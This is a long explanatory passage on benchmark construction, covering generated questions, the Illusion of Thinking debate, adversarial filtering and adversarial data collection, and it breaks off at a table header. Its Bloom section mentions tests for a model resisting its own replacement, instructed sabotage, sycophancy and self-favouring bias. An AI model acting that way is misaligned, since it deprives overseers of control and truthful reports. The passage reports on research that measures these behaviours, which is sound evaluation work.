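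Changing a game's rules is a stronger safeguard than writing new code for the same game. Ying and colleagues had two players from outside the team each propose changes to the games, and a language model implemented them. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a platform. In the new version, the cat can leave the platform to chase the mouse, but only when it can see the mouse, so the player has to keep track of what the cat can see. The team left these variants out of the main test, so there are no scores showing whether models that can play the original games can adapt to the new rules.

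## Generating new questions with a program or a language model

A program can generate written questions as well as game levels, and it can compute the correct answer to each one. The GSM-Symbolic templates do this too, but each starts from a problem that a person wrote. A question generator creates the problem itself by sampling a structure, computing the solution, and putting the structure into words. It later checks the model's response against the solution. Language models can write questions on far more subjects, but nothing guarantees that their answers are correct.

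### From a computation graph to a question

*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on questions generated by a program, written as $\mathcal F(\mathcal G(\mathcal C))$. The constraints $\mathcal C$ limit what the generation algorithm $\mathcal G$ may produce, and the description function $\mathcal F$ turns the result into text. Five of the seven tasks, including arithmetic and logic, use a tree of operations in which each value depends on the values below it. The other two are about routes through a network.

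One of their arithmetic problems comes about as follows:

1. The program draws the last operation first, in this case a subtraction. It then draws an operation for each of the two inputs, an addition and a square root, and picks random starting values from 1 to 10. The addition gets 9 and 3, and the square root gets 4.
2. It computes the solution from the starting values: 9 + 3 = 12, √4 = 2, and 12 − 2 = 10.
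3. It writes a sentence for each value and adds a question. With simpler names and wording than the original, the result is: "A is 9. B is 3. C is 4. D is the sum of A and B. E is the square root of C. F is D minus E. What is F?"
4. It finds the number in the model's response and accepts it if it is close enough to 10.

The constraints rule out steps that have no answer, such as dividing by zero. The last step also needs care. With $a$ for the model's answer and $g$ for the correct one, Zhu and colleagues accept an answer if

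$$\frac{|a-g|}{g+\epsilon}\le\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the permitted error, such as 0.01%, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. As printed, this rule accepts any answer at all when the correct one is negative, because the left side can then never be above zero. Subtractions often give negative results, so a checker should divide by $|g|+\epsilon$ instead.

### Setting the difficulty

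Zhu and colleagues use four difficulty levels. For arithmetic, the levels differ in the tree's depth (its number of layers) and its width (how many values each operation combines). These two numbers also determine how many different problems the generator can make. A tree of depth $d$ and width $w$ has $s=w^{d-1}$ starting values and $m=1+w+\dots+w^{d-2}$ operations. If the program chooses among $k$ kinds of operation and $n$ numbers, the count of possible trees is

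$$N=k^{m}\,n^{s},$$

and Zhu and colleagues show that two trees drawn independently match with a probability of $1/N$.

The table applies this formula to six operations and ten starting values. It treats every operation as taking the full number of inputs, although a square root takes only one.

| Level | Depth | Width | Operations | Starting values | Possible problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
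| D1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 600 |
| D2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.2 million |
| D3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 1.3 trillion |
| D4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 28 trillion |

Repeats are practically impossible at the highest level but common at the lowest, where a test of 500 problems drawn from 600 would contain about 160 repeats. The generator can reduce this number by adding irrelevant descriptions or extra links between values, which also make the problems harder. It can also change the order of the sentences, for example by describing the final result first.

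GPT-3.5-Turbo's arithmetic score fell by 23% from the easiest level to the hardest, and greater depth lowered the score more than the other changes did. Zhu and colleagues also gave the hardest mathematical and logical problems to 82 people with at least a bachelor's degree. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo beat the human average on most of these tasks, so a model's failure on a deep tree is weak evidence that it lacks an ability most people have.

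Four models, including phi-1.5 and WizardMath-13B, scored zero on every task. Zhu and colleagues suggest that contamination or poor training data could explain why some of these models had done so well on older benchmarks. But two of the tasks have only "true" and "false" as possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of zero on those tasks more likely means the models did not put their answers inside the triple angle brackets specified in the prompt. Evaluators should count unreadable responses separately from wrong answers.

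### Reasoning Gym

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) collected more than 100 generators in *REASONING GYM*, including 32 for algorithms and 18 for games. They built it mainly to train models by reinforcement learning but also used it as a test. Each generator comes with a program that checks answers without human judgment. For prime factorization, the program can compare the response with the one correct answer. Other tasks have several correct answers, such as a maze with two equally short routes. A checker that stored only one route would reject the other, so it should follow the model's moves through the maze instead.

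A correct checker doesn't help if the question is unclear. In a published example of the shortest-path task, the instructions first ask for a sequence of directions and then for the length of the path. The stored answer is "up right right", so a model that answers "3" fails even though it followed the last instruction. An ambiguous description function can spoil every item it produces, not just one as with a handwritten question.

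Stojanovski and colleagues' easy setting for prime factorization draws numbers from 2 to 1,000, so it can produce at most 999 different questions. Their claim that no two generated problems are identical therefore can't be true of every generator.

They tested models on an easy and a hard setting of each task. On the hard settings, o3-mini scored 63.5% overall, DeepSeek-R1 59.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.3%. The next table shows the categories where o3-mini's score dropped most from easy to hard, in percent.

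| Category | Generators | Drop, o3-mini | Drop, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2 | 71.9 | 61.8 |
| Graphs | 6 | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| Geometry | 4 | 33.1 | 11.8 |
| Algorithms | 32 | 25.6 | 27.9 |

Stojanovski and colleagues call these drops a "difficulty cliff" and take them as a sign that the models' abilities are shallow. But with only two difficulty settings, we can't tell a sudden drop from a steady decline, and the hard problems are often just much longer. In one task, the model lists the numbers in a square grid in spiral order. The easy grids have 2 to 10 rows and the hard ones have 25 to 50, so a hard problem can require copying 2,500 numbers correctly. A model that copies each number with 99.9% accuracy would get 90% of the largest easy grids right but only 8% of the largest hard ones.

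Some of the hard settings aren't clearly harder. The easy version of a 4×4 Sudoku leaves 8 to 12 squares empty, while the hard version leaves 6 to 10. An evaluator should plot accuracy against one parameter at a time, over several values, and check that people also find the higher values harder.

The tested models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current systems. The generators and settings are public, so anyone can test newer models on new questions produced at the same settings. Later collections are larger. *RLVE* (2025), for example, has 400 training environments.

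### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute over generated problems is about four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper used them to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

| Puzzle | Task | What sets the size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | *n* disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
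| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers in a row by sliding and jumping | *n* checkers of each colour need (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present | The number of pairs and the capacity of the boat |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | The number of blocks |

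The models had to list all their moves, and a simulator checked each one. This is safer than relying on a model's own account of its solution. In one example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model, made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. After 63 moves, it reported that it had finished, but seven disks need at least 127.

Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. They compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek with and without reasoning, and also measured the accuracy of o3-mini. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles, accuracy fell to almost zero for both kinds. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had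 room for longer ones. For two of the puzzles, putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalize.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with Claude Opus, pointed out that the original River Crossing test included unsolvable puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The models scored zero on these whatever they answered. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. Any number of pairs can cross if the boat holds four or more people, but if it holds *k* people and *k* is three or less, at most 2*k* − 1 pairs can cross.

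A simulator can check moves without having a solution, so it doesn't catch this kind of error, but a solver would have. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 situations, and a program can search them all almost instantly. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the test to fewer than six pairs. They argue that their conclusion still holds because most of the models already failed at three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

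Lawsen also objected that a long solution may not fit in the model's output. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces), so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had a limit of 64,000. The limit is a good reason to exclude the largest puzzles, and the revised paper stops at 12 disks. But as Lawsen acknowledges, it can't explain the collapse, which came at about eight disks. He suggests that models stop before they reach the limit, and quotes one that stopped listing moves to avoid making its answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues respond that the first illegal move usually comes long before the end of the solution. With eight disks, for example, it came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

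When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they did very well, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may have memorized it, and writing it is a different task from carrying out thousands of moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the output-length explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position where the previous answer ended. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, so output length can't be the whole explanation.

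### What remains of the claim

The collapse may be a result of how the puzzle grows. Each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and a single illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each move right with an independent probability of 99.5%, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.995 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
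| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

This looks like a sudden loss of ability when plotted against the number of disks, but the model is equally reliable at every size. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on a ten-disk puzzle, with the disk labels shuffled to rule out memorized solutions. The models had to give only the first *c* moves. Accuracy collapsed when *c* was large, and the curve fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate. The paper takes this as evidence that the collapse isn't a failure of reasoning.

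A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before the 50th with 12. At a constant rate, its first mistake would come equally early in both puzzles, so the larger puzzle seems to have made each move less reliable. Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling of its output, and it still collapsed, so sampling wasn't the source of the errors. However, a model can accumulate mistakes without sampling.

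River Crossing is a better test of planning because its solutions are short. But not all reasoning models failed at three pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with any solvable puzzle in which the boat held two people, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, a combination that leaves few ways to cross safely. So the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty, even within one type of puzzle. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran only ten trials at each setting, but the difference in results is large.

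The evidence still supports the narrower claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a few hundred simple steps in a row, even when given the algorithm. This matters to anyone who wants a model to do long calculations without a computer program, but it doesn't show that the models lack a general ability to reason.

Later work suggests that solution length is not a fixed barrier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tests systems built on language models with Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. The success announced in the title is that of a whole system, so it isn't directly comparable with a single model's answer to a single prompt. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine adjustable puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, and still describes a sharp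 collapse on Tower of Hanoi once a solution is longer than a model can keep track of. Reports of the size at which a model fails should therefore include the model's name, the prompt and any tools it could use.

### Language models as question writers

Programs can only generate questions about subjects that someone has reduced to rules, and the questions tend to sound artificial. Zhu and colleagues tried to make theirs more natural by having GPT-4 turn the arithmetic problem above into a story. A warehouse has room for 9 crates, and 3 more in an additional area. The owner buys 4 special crates that take up the space of 2 regular ones when stacked, and the problem is to find the warehouse's new total storage capacity.

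The program's answer is 10, but a careful reader could answer 12, since putting crates in a warehouse doesn't reduce its total capacity. The story also gives away the square root, because in it the 4 crates take up the space of 2. Zhu and colleagues decided that such rewrites were too hard to verify and kept the plain wording. In general, a language model can produce a wider range of questions than a program can, but without the program's certainty about the answers.

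*AutoBencher* (2024) accepts this uncertainty and treats making a benchmark as a search. The user specifies what the questions should do, such as be difficult for current models or reveal differences between models that existing benchmarks miss. A language model then proposes topics, writes questions and answers about them, and uses other models' scores to propose better topics. The same method can search for harmful requests that models fail to refuse, and it found some disguised as philosophical discussion.

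Such a search can mistake wrong gold labels for difficulty. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the questions on each of two topics. If 2% of the labels on the first topic are wrong and 20% on the second, and the model never matches a wrong label, its measured scores will be 78% and 64%. The search will then prefer the second topic because more of its labels are wrong. *AutoBencher* includes a human check and warns users to do their own before drawing conclusions, since automatic generation can produce strange or unimportant results. Checking is most useful on the topics that seem hardest, because the search will have collected the errors there. The question writer can also work from a reliable source, such as an encyclopedia article, that the tested model isn't given.

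### Bloom

Some evaluations have no correct answer to check. Bloom, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, builds a set of tests for one behaviour that the researcher chooses, such as a model trying to prevent its own replacement, and measures how often and how severely the model shows it. Anthropic says automation is useful because such tests take a long time to develop and become outdated when they leak into training data or when models improve. Its earlier tool, Petri, explores a model's behaviour more broadly through conversations with simulated users.

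The process has four stages, according to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, a summary of the tool. The first stage interprets the researcher's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, the second generates scenarios, the third runs them with the tested model, and the fourth scores the resulting transcripts. The scenario replaces the question, and the score replaces a comparison with a gold label.

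Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that Bloom's scores correlated strongly with their own hand-labelled judgments and reliably distinguished ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. The team also released results for 16 models on four behaviours. Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour* lists these as delusional sycophancy (going along with a user's false beliefs), instructed sabotage over a long task, self-preservation, and bias in the model's own favour.

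Both checks are better evidence for the scoring than for the scenarios. A strong correlation means that Bloom and people tend to rank transcripts in the same order, but Bloom could still score all of them too severely, which would matter for a claim such as "the model does this in 10% of cases". Telling an ordinary model from a deliberately altered one is also easier than telling two ordinary models apart. Neither check establishes that the scenarios resemble real use, or that a model would behave the same way if it didn't recognize them as tests. A researcher can check the scenarios by having people read a random sample and judge whether each one is plausible and gives the model a real opportunity to show the behaviour.

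### Combining the two

An evaluator can get some of the benefits of both methods by having a program compute the answer and a language model write the story. Someone who hasn't seen the original structure then solves the question, and the evaluator keeps it only if the two answers agree. This check would probably have caught the warehouse problem. A second language model can do the solving at low cost, but it may share the writer's misunderstandings, and discarding every question it gets wrong would also remove the hardest valid ones. A person should therefore review each disagreement before the question is discarded.

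Language models can also build items that a computer can run. In *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026), agents build software-engineering benchmarks from a written specification. They search for suitable cases, set up the software each one needs and run the result in a fresh environment. This takes an average of 36 minutes and costs $0.79 per item. A successful run rules out many defects, but Bouzenia and Pradel note that other aspects of validity still need checking. For example, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that a programming test can run perfectly and still reject a correct solution.

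## Filtering items against a model

A generator can write far more items than a test needs, so the evaluator has to choose among them. Adversarial filtering removes or replaces the items that are easy for an adversary model. It began as a way to remove annotation artifacts, which can make items easy. But an item can also be easy because it tests the ability plainly, or hard because its gold label is wrong. How well filtering works depends on whether the procedure can distinguish these cases.

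### The SWAG algorithm

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method with 113,000 multiple-choice questions about video captions. Each question describes a moment in a video, starts the next sentence and offers four endings. In one of them, a woman sits down at a piano on stage. The right ending, taken from the video's real next caption, has her setting her fingers on the keys, while a wrong one has her sister playing with a doll. To avoid artifacts like those that crowd workers had left in SNLI, the team had a language model write the wrong endings. The algorithm works as follows:

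1. The language model writes 1,023 different wrong endings for each context. The question uses nine of them at a time.
2. The program splits the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. It trains a classifier on the training part to tell true endings from machine-written ones.
4. For each question in the test part, it looks for easy wrong endings, meaning those that the classifier scores below the true one. It replaces two of them with harder endings from the unused ones.
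5. It goes back to step 2 with a new random split and continues until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

Repeated splitting puts every question in the test part at some point. The finished dataset should then be hard for the classifier no matter which questions it trains on.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a question has three wrong endings instead of nine. The classifier scores the true ending at 0.60 and the wrong ones at 0.75, 0.40 and 0.10. The endings at 0.40 and 0.10 are easy because they score below 0.60. The one at 0.75 stays, since the classifier already prefers it to the truth. The published algorithm requires only that a replacement score higher than the ending it replaces:

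| Score of the unused ending | May it replace the 0.40? | May it replace the 0.10? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.30 | No | Yes |
| 0.05 | No | No |

If the program picks the endings that score 0.80 and 0.50, the wrong endings score 0.75, 0.80 and 0.50, and the true ending drops from second place to third. The prose description in *SWAG* is stricter than the algorithm. It requires replacements that the classifier gets wrong, so only the ending at 0.80 would qualify. Under either rule, the scores apply for only one round, because the next round trains a new classifier.

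The classifier combined four simple models of style. One used the lengths of the texts and their predictability under a language model. The other three used the words of the second sentence, though one of these received only the 100 most common words and the parts of speech of the rest. Zellers and colleagues chose these features because such features shouldn't reveal what happens next in a video. For the first 100 rounds, filtering used only the model of length and predictability, and this lowered the full ensemble's accuracy only slightly. Once filtering used all four models, accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

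A crowd worker then saw the true ending with five filtered ones, rated each as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best two. The true ending was among those two 73.7% of the time. Workers also rated a third of the machine-written endings as likely, so the search for endings that fool a classifier had found many that could reasonably be right. The team dropped any wrong ending that a worker considered best or gibberish. The whole dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents per question.

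Five people answering by majority vote got 88% of a sample of 100 questions right, while the best model scored 59.2%. The type of word-based classifier that had reached 67% on SNLI without the premise scored 29.0% here, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But a stronger model that saw only the endings scored 42.9%, so some artifacts had survived the filter.

### BERT, and a harder version

Later in 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that scored over 86% on SWAG. BERT had mostly learned to recognize machine-written text, as *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) showed by training and testing it on damaged versions of the questions. With the context removed, its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. With the words of each ending also shuffled, it still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on intact questions.

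A better filter alone would not have prevented this. When the team repeated the filtering with BERT as the adversary model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's language model, but it fell below 30% on endings from GPT, a newer language model. A filter can't write a new ending, as a human author could. It can only choose among the endings it has, so replacing one with another doesn't help if all 1,023 candidates share a flaw that the adversary can detect.

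HellaSwag used GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, to filter them. It also added how-to articles from the website WikiHow. On these articles, filtering brought BERT's accuracy down to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Accuracy stayed higher with longer endings because a longer text gives the generator more chances to make a detectable mistake. HellaSwag settled on two sentences, which people could still judge easily.

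The endings for video captions were short, and after filtering, people chose the right one only 60% of the time. Workers then rejected realistic wrong endings over several rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94%, but BERT's accuracy rose too. So part of the difficulty the filter had added came from questions without a clear answer.

On the finished set of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. Every other model scored lower, even though the questions had been filtered against BERT-Large. To test how hard the questions might be for a model stronger than the filter, the team filtered the WikiHow questions with BERT-Base, which has about a third as many parameters as BERT-Large. BERT-Large scored 63% on them.

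Zellers and colleagues estimated that reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take a billion hours on a single graphics processor unless algorithms or computers improved. Models came close within a few years. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, answered 92% of the questions correctly (*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, first released as *What the HellaSwag?*). Scores this close to human accuracy leave little room for HellaSwag to distinguish between strong models.

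### What a HellaSwag score measures

Chizhov and colleagues doubt that the benchmark ever measured common sense. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in the part researchers normally use for testing. On a sample, its judgments agreed with people's about as well as two people agreed with each other.

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| A wrong ending is implausible whatever the context | 85.1% |
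| A wrong ending contains language errors | 68.6% |
| The right ending contains language errors | 24.1% |
| More than one ending is right | 8.0% |
| The gold label is not the best ending | 1.1% |

Chizhov and colleagues then removed the context and ran ten models on the endings alone. On average, 68% of the predictions stayed the same, and all ten models answered 18% of the questions correctly without the context. Contamination could let a model recognize the right ending, but the models often repeated their wrong answers too, which memorizing the gold labels wouldn't explain. Chizhov and colleagues can't rule out contamination for models with undisclosed training data.

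The 68% may overstate how often the context is ignored. An ending can be both the most natural text and the best continuation, so a model that chooses it with and without the context may still have used the context when it was given. Qwen 2.5's accuracies are easier to interpret. It scored 92% with the context and 70% without, so the context added 22 points to a score that was already 45 points above chance.

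Filtering against a model removes only the flaws that model can detect, a weakness that BERT's results on SWAG had already exposed. HellaSwag's filter removed the flaws that BERT could detect in 2019, but later models detect others in the same GPT endings. Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve HellaSwag eventually, and proposed building a new dataset each time that happened, using the best generator and filter then available.

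### Deleting items with AFLite

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes whole items instead of replacing wrong answers, so it needs no generator and works on datasets that people have written. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) first used it on sentences modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests the use of common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, so "it" means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Pairs of sentences like these are called twins.

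Crowd workers wrote 77,000 of these questions, with a blank in place of the pronoun, and other workers approved 53,000. AFLite then went through five steps:

1. It fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 questions and discards them. RoBERTa converts each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers that represents it. This happens only once, which keeps the later steps cheap.
2. It trains 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, to predict the answer from these numbers. Each classifier then makes predictions for the questions it didn't train on.
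3. It gives every question a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. It deletes the questions with the highest scores, up to 500 at a time, provided they score at least 0.75.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 and stops once fewer than 500 questions reach the threshold, or once too few remain to train the classifiers.

With $E(i)$ for the predictions about question $i$ and $y_i$ for its gold label, the score is

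$$\tilde p(i)=\frac{|\{\hat y\in E(i):\hat y=y_i\}|}{|E(i)|}.$$

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers make a prediction for each question. If 40 of them are right, the score is 0.80 and AFLite may delete the question. If 35 are right, the score is 0.70 and the question stays. AFLite sets no lower limit on the score, so it also keeps questions whose clues point to the wrong answer and can keep mislabelled ones.

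Some of the deleted questions had clues that counting words would not reveal. In one pair, a monkey loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can match "exciting" with "loved" and "dull" with "ignored" without knowing anything about monkeys or toys.

AFLite left 12,282 questions. People scored 94.0% on the test questions and RoBERTa scored 79.1%, but RoBERTa did no better than chance when it saw only the words near the blank. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it scored at chance level on the test, but it scored 74.7% when they trained it on 10,234 questions that included deleted ones. The model therefore learned something from the deleted questions that also worked on the filtered test, either because many of those questions were sound or because the test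 still shares patterns with them.

AFLite can also delete one twin and keep the other, which removes the protection that the pair provided. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the questions left after filtering have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. That paper also says that many of the remaining sentences don't meet the criteria for a Winograd schema. By then, the best system on the WinoGrande leaderboard had reached 91.2%, but the paper argues that this happened without much progress in commonsense reasoning. GPT-4 scored 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

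### Weak and strong adversaries

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) tested AFLite more thoroughly. It filtered SNLI three times, using representations from a different model each time, and measured how well people and a fully trained RoBERTa did on the remaining items.

| Model that supplied the representation | Training items left | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|
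| None (original SNLI) | 550,000 | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM with GloVe word vectors | 138,000 | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 109,000 | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6% | 77.8% |

Having less training data explains little of the drop in RoBERTa's score, since it still scored 88.3% when trained on a random 92,000 items from the original set. Filtering repeatedly also made the set harder than filtering once. RoBERTa scored 72.1% after a single pass that deleted the most predictable items and 62.6% after the full procedure.

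The strongest filter lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 30 points, but it also lowered human accuracy by 10 (last column). Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite can delete items that are easy for legitimate reasons. The human score may also have dropped because ambiguous and mislabelled items make up a larger share of the filtered set.

There is separate evidence that the deleted items encouraged shortcuts. Models fail the HANS test if they assume that two sentences agree because they share words. On one of its three parts, RoBERTa scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 46.3% after training on the third that AFLite kept. Training on a random third gave only 19.6%, so the improvement came from which items AFLite kept.

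### ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) applied adversarial filtering to natural photographs. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, so that every error would be serious, and downloaded photographs of them from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. The adversary model was ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, in two versions. They discarded a photograph if the model classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the right class a probability above 15%.

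The counts for dragonflies show how selective the process was:

| Stage | Dragonfly photographs |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Left after the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
| Left after limiting each type of confusion to 15 images | 1,452 |
| Chosen by hand | 80 |

The limit in the third row keeps one common mistake, such as classifying a Persian cat as a lynx, from making up too much of the dataset. Graduate students chose the final photographs over several months, because many photographs contain objects from more than one class. The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs, and the team estimates that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

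Models that weren't used in the filtering also misclassified most of the photographs. DenseNet-121 scored around 2%, while ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on normal images of the same classes. The best of the newer designs in the paper, a vision transformer, scored 28.2%. These scores are several years old and don't describe current systems. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and noticed that classifiers often relied on the surroundings, for instance by labeling a picture of snow as a shovel.

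AFLite deletes the easiest items and keeps everything of medium difficulty, but the ImageNet-A filter keeps only photographs that the model it filters against misclassifies. ImageNet-A is therefore useful for finding weaknesses that models share. Like any set of items chosen for their difficulty, it is not useful for estimating how often a classifier fails.

### Which adversary, what it sees and when to stop

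A weak adversary leaves artifacts that the next model can exploit, as happened with SWAG. A strong one keeps the benchmark difficult for longer but removes more sound items. The evidence is mixed on whether it also unfairly disadvantages itself and closely related models. BERT-Large did best on HellaSwag despite being the adversary, and BERT scored lower on the SNLI items left after filtering with RoBERTa (57.0%) than on those left after filtering with BERT itself (61.8%). In these cases, the adversary's strength mattered more than how closely it was related to the tested model. Heavy filtering can also make rankings unstable and lower agreement among annotators.

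Filtering against several models keeps any one model's quirks from determining which items remain. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests whether models can detect grammatical errors in several languages, uses items that at least two of five models got wrong. Some current models do barely better than chance on these items. On 541 other items, the same models' answers had correlations of 0.68 to 0.94 with the right answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at most one of the five filtering models got each of those 541 items wrong, so they are easier than average, and accuracy on ordinary text probably lies between the two results. Evaluators can estimate it directly, with almost no extra work, by setting aside a random sample before filtering.

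The evaluator also chooses what input the adversary gets. SWAG's style models couldn't solve the questions properly, so any item they got right was suspect, but they were too simple to detect the patterns that BERT detected. An adversary given the whole question can solve it by legitimate means, so the filter removes good items along with bad ones. A compromise is to use a strong model but hide part of the input, such as SWAG's context or SNLI's premise. If the model still answers correctly, it has probably used an artifact. Some endings would be absurd in any context, so this isn't certain, but it is a better reason to delete an item than difficulty alone.

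The stopping rule, such as AFLite's threshold, determines how much of the original dataset remains. When Le Bras and colleagues lowered the threshold for SNLI, the filtered training set shrank from 182,000 items to 92,000. If the rule depends only on the adversary's accuracy, filtering will continue after the artifacts are gone, because ambiguous and mislabelled items also lower that accuracy. *BenchBench* (2026) similarly argues that when language models write questions to stump other models, a lower score is most informative if the questions are still valid and still separate strong models from weak ones. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that future methods take human performance into account. The evaluator could have people answer a small sample every few rounds and go back to the last version on which they did as well as on the original.

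## Asking people to write items that a model gets wrong

Unlike a filter, people can write new items, and they can target a model's weaknesses if they see its answers while they work. In adversarial data collection, a writer tries to produce an item that the model gets wrong but other people get right, so the procedure also needs people to check the items.

### The Adversarial NLI procedure

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used this method for natural language inference, the task behind SNLI. The model judges whether a short text (the context) entails a statement (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. The team collected the dataset, ANLI for short, in three rounds, each with these steps:

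1. A crowd worker, the writer, receives a context and a target label. The instructions describe the three labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither of the two.
2. The writer produces a hypothesis that fits the target label. The adversary model labels it immediately, and the writer sees the probability the model gave each label.
3. If the model picks the target label, the writer tries again with the same context and label, up to 5 times in round 1 and 10 times in later rounds. If the model picks another label, the writer explains why it may have failed, and the task ends.
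4. Two other people, the verifiers, label each item that the model got wrong. If both agree with the writer, the item is a verified error. If they disagree with each other, a third verifier breaks the tie. Verifiers who agree on a different label can overrule the writer, and the team discards an item on which nobody agrees.
5. The team builds the test set only from verified errors, in equal numbers for each label. The training set also includes items that the model got right, which nobody verified.
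6. The team trains a new model on the enlarged training data and uses it as the adversary in the next round.

Writers received a bonus only for errors that the verifiers confirmed, so they had little to gain from mislabelled items. Pay also rose as the rounds became harder.

In round 1, writers tried to fool a single BERT-Large model trained on SNLI and a similar dataset. In rounds 2 and 3, the program picked a model at random for each attempt from a group of RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds. This kept writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. The contexts came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and round 3 added news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to articles, among other sources.

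One item from round 2 illustrates the steps. The context explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction, and the writer's hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labelled it as entailment, perhaps because the hypothesis repeats many words from the context. The first verifier chose contradiction. The second chose neutral, which is defensible, since the context doesn't state that melee weapons are no good at a distance. The third chose contradiction, which made the item a verified error.

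Other writers used wordplay. One context described *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror remake of a 1978 film of the same name, and the hypothesis was that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. Both verifiers accepted this as entailed, and it was true of the two films in 2019. In 2026, they are about 48 and 22, so the gold label is out of date.

### What the three rounds produced

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
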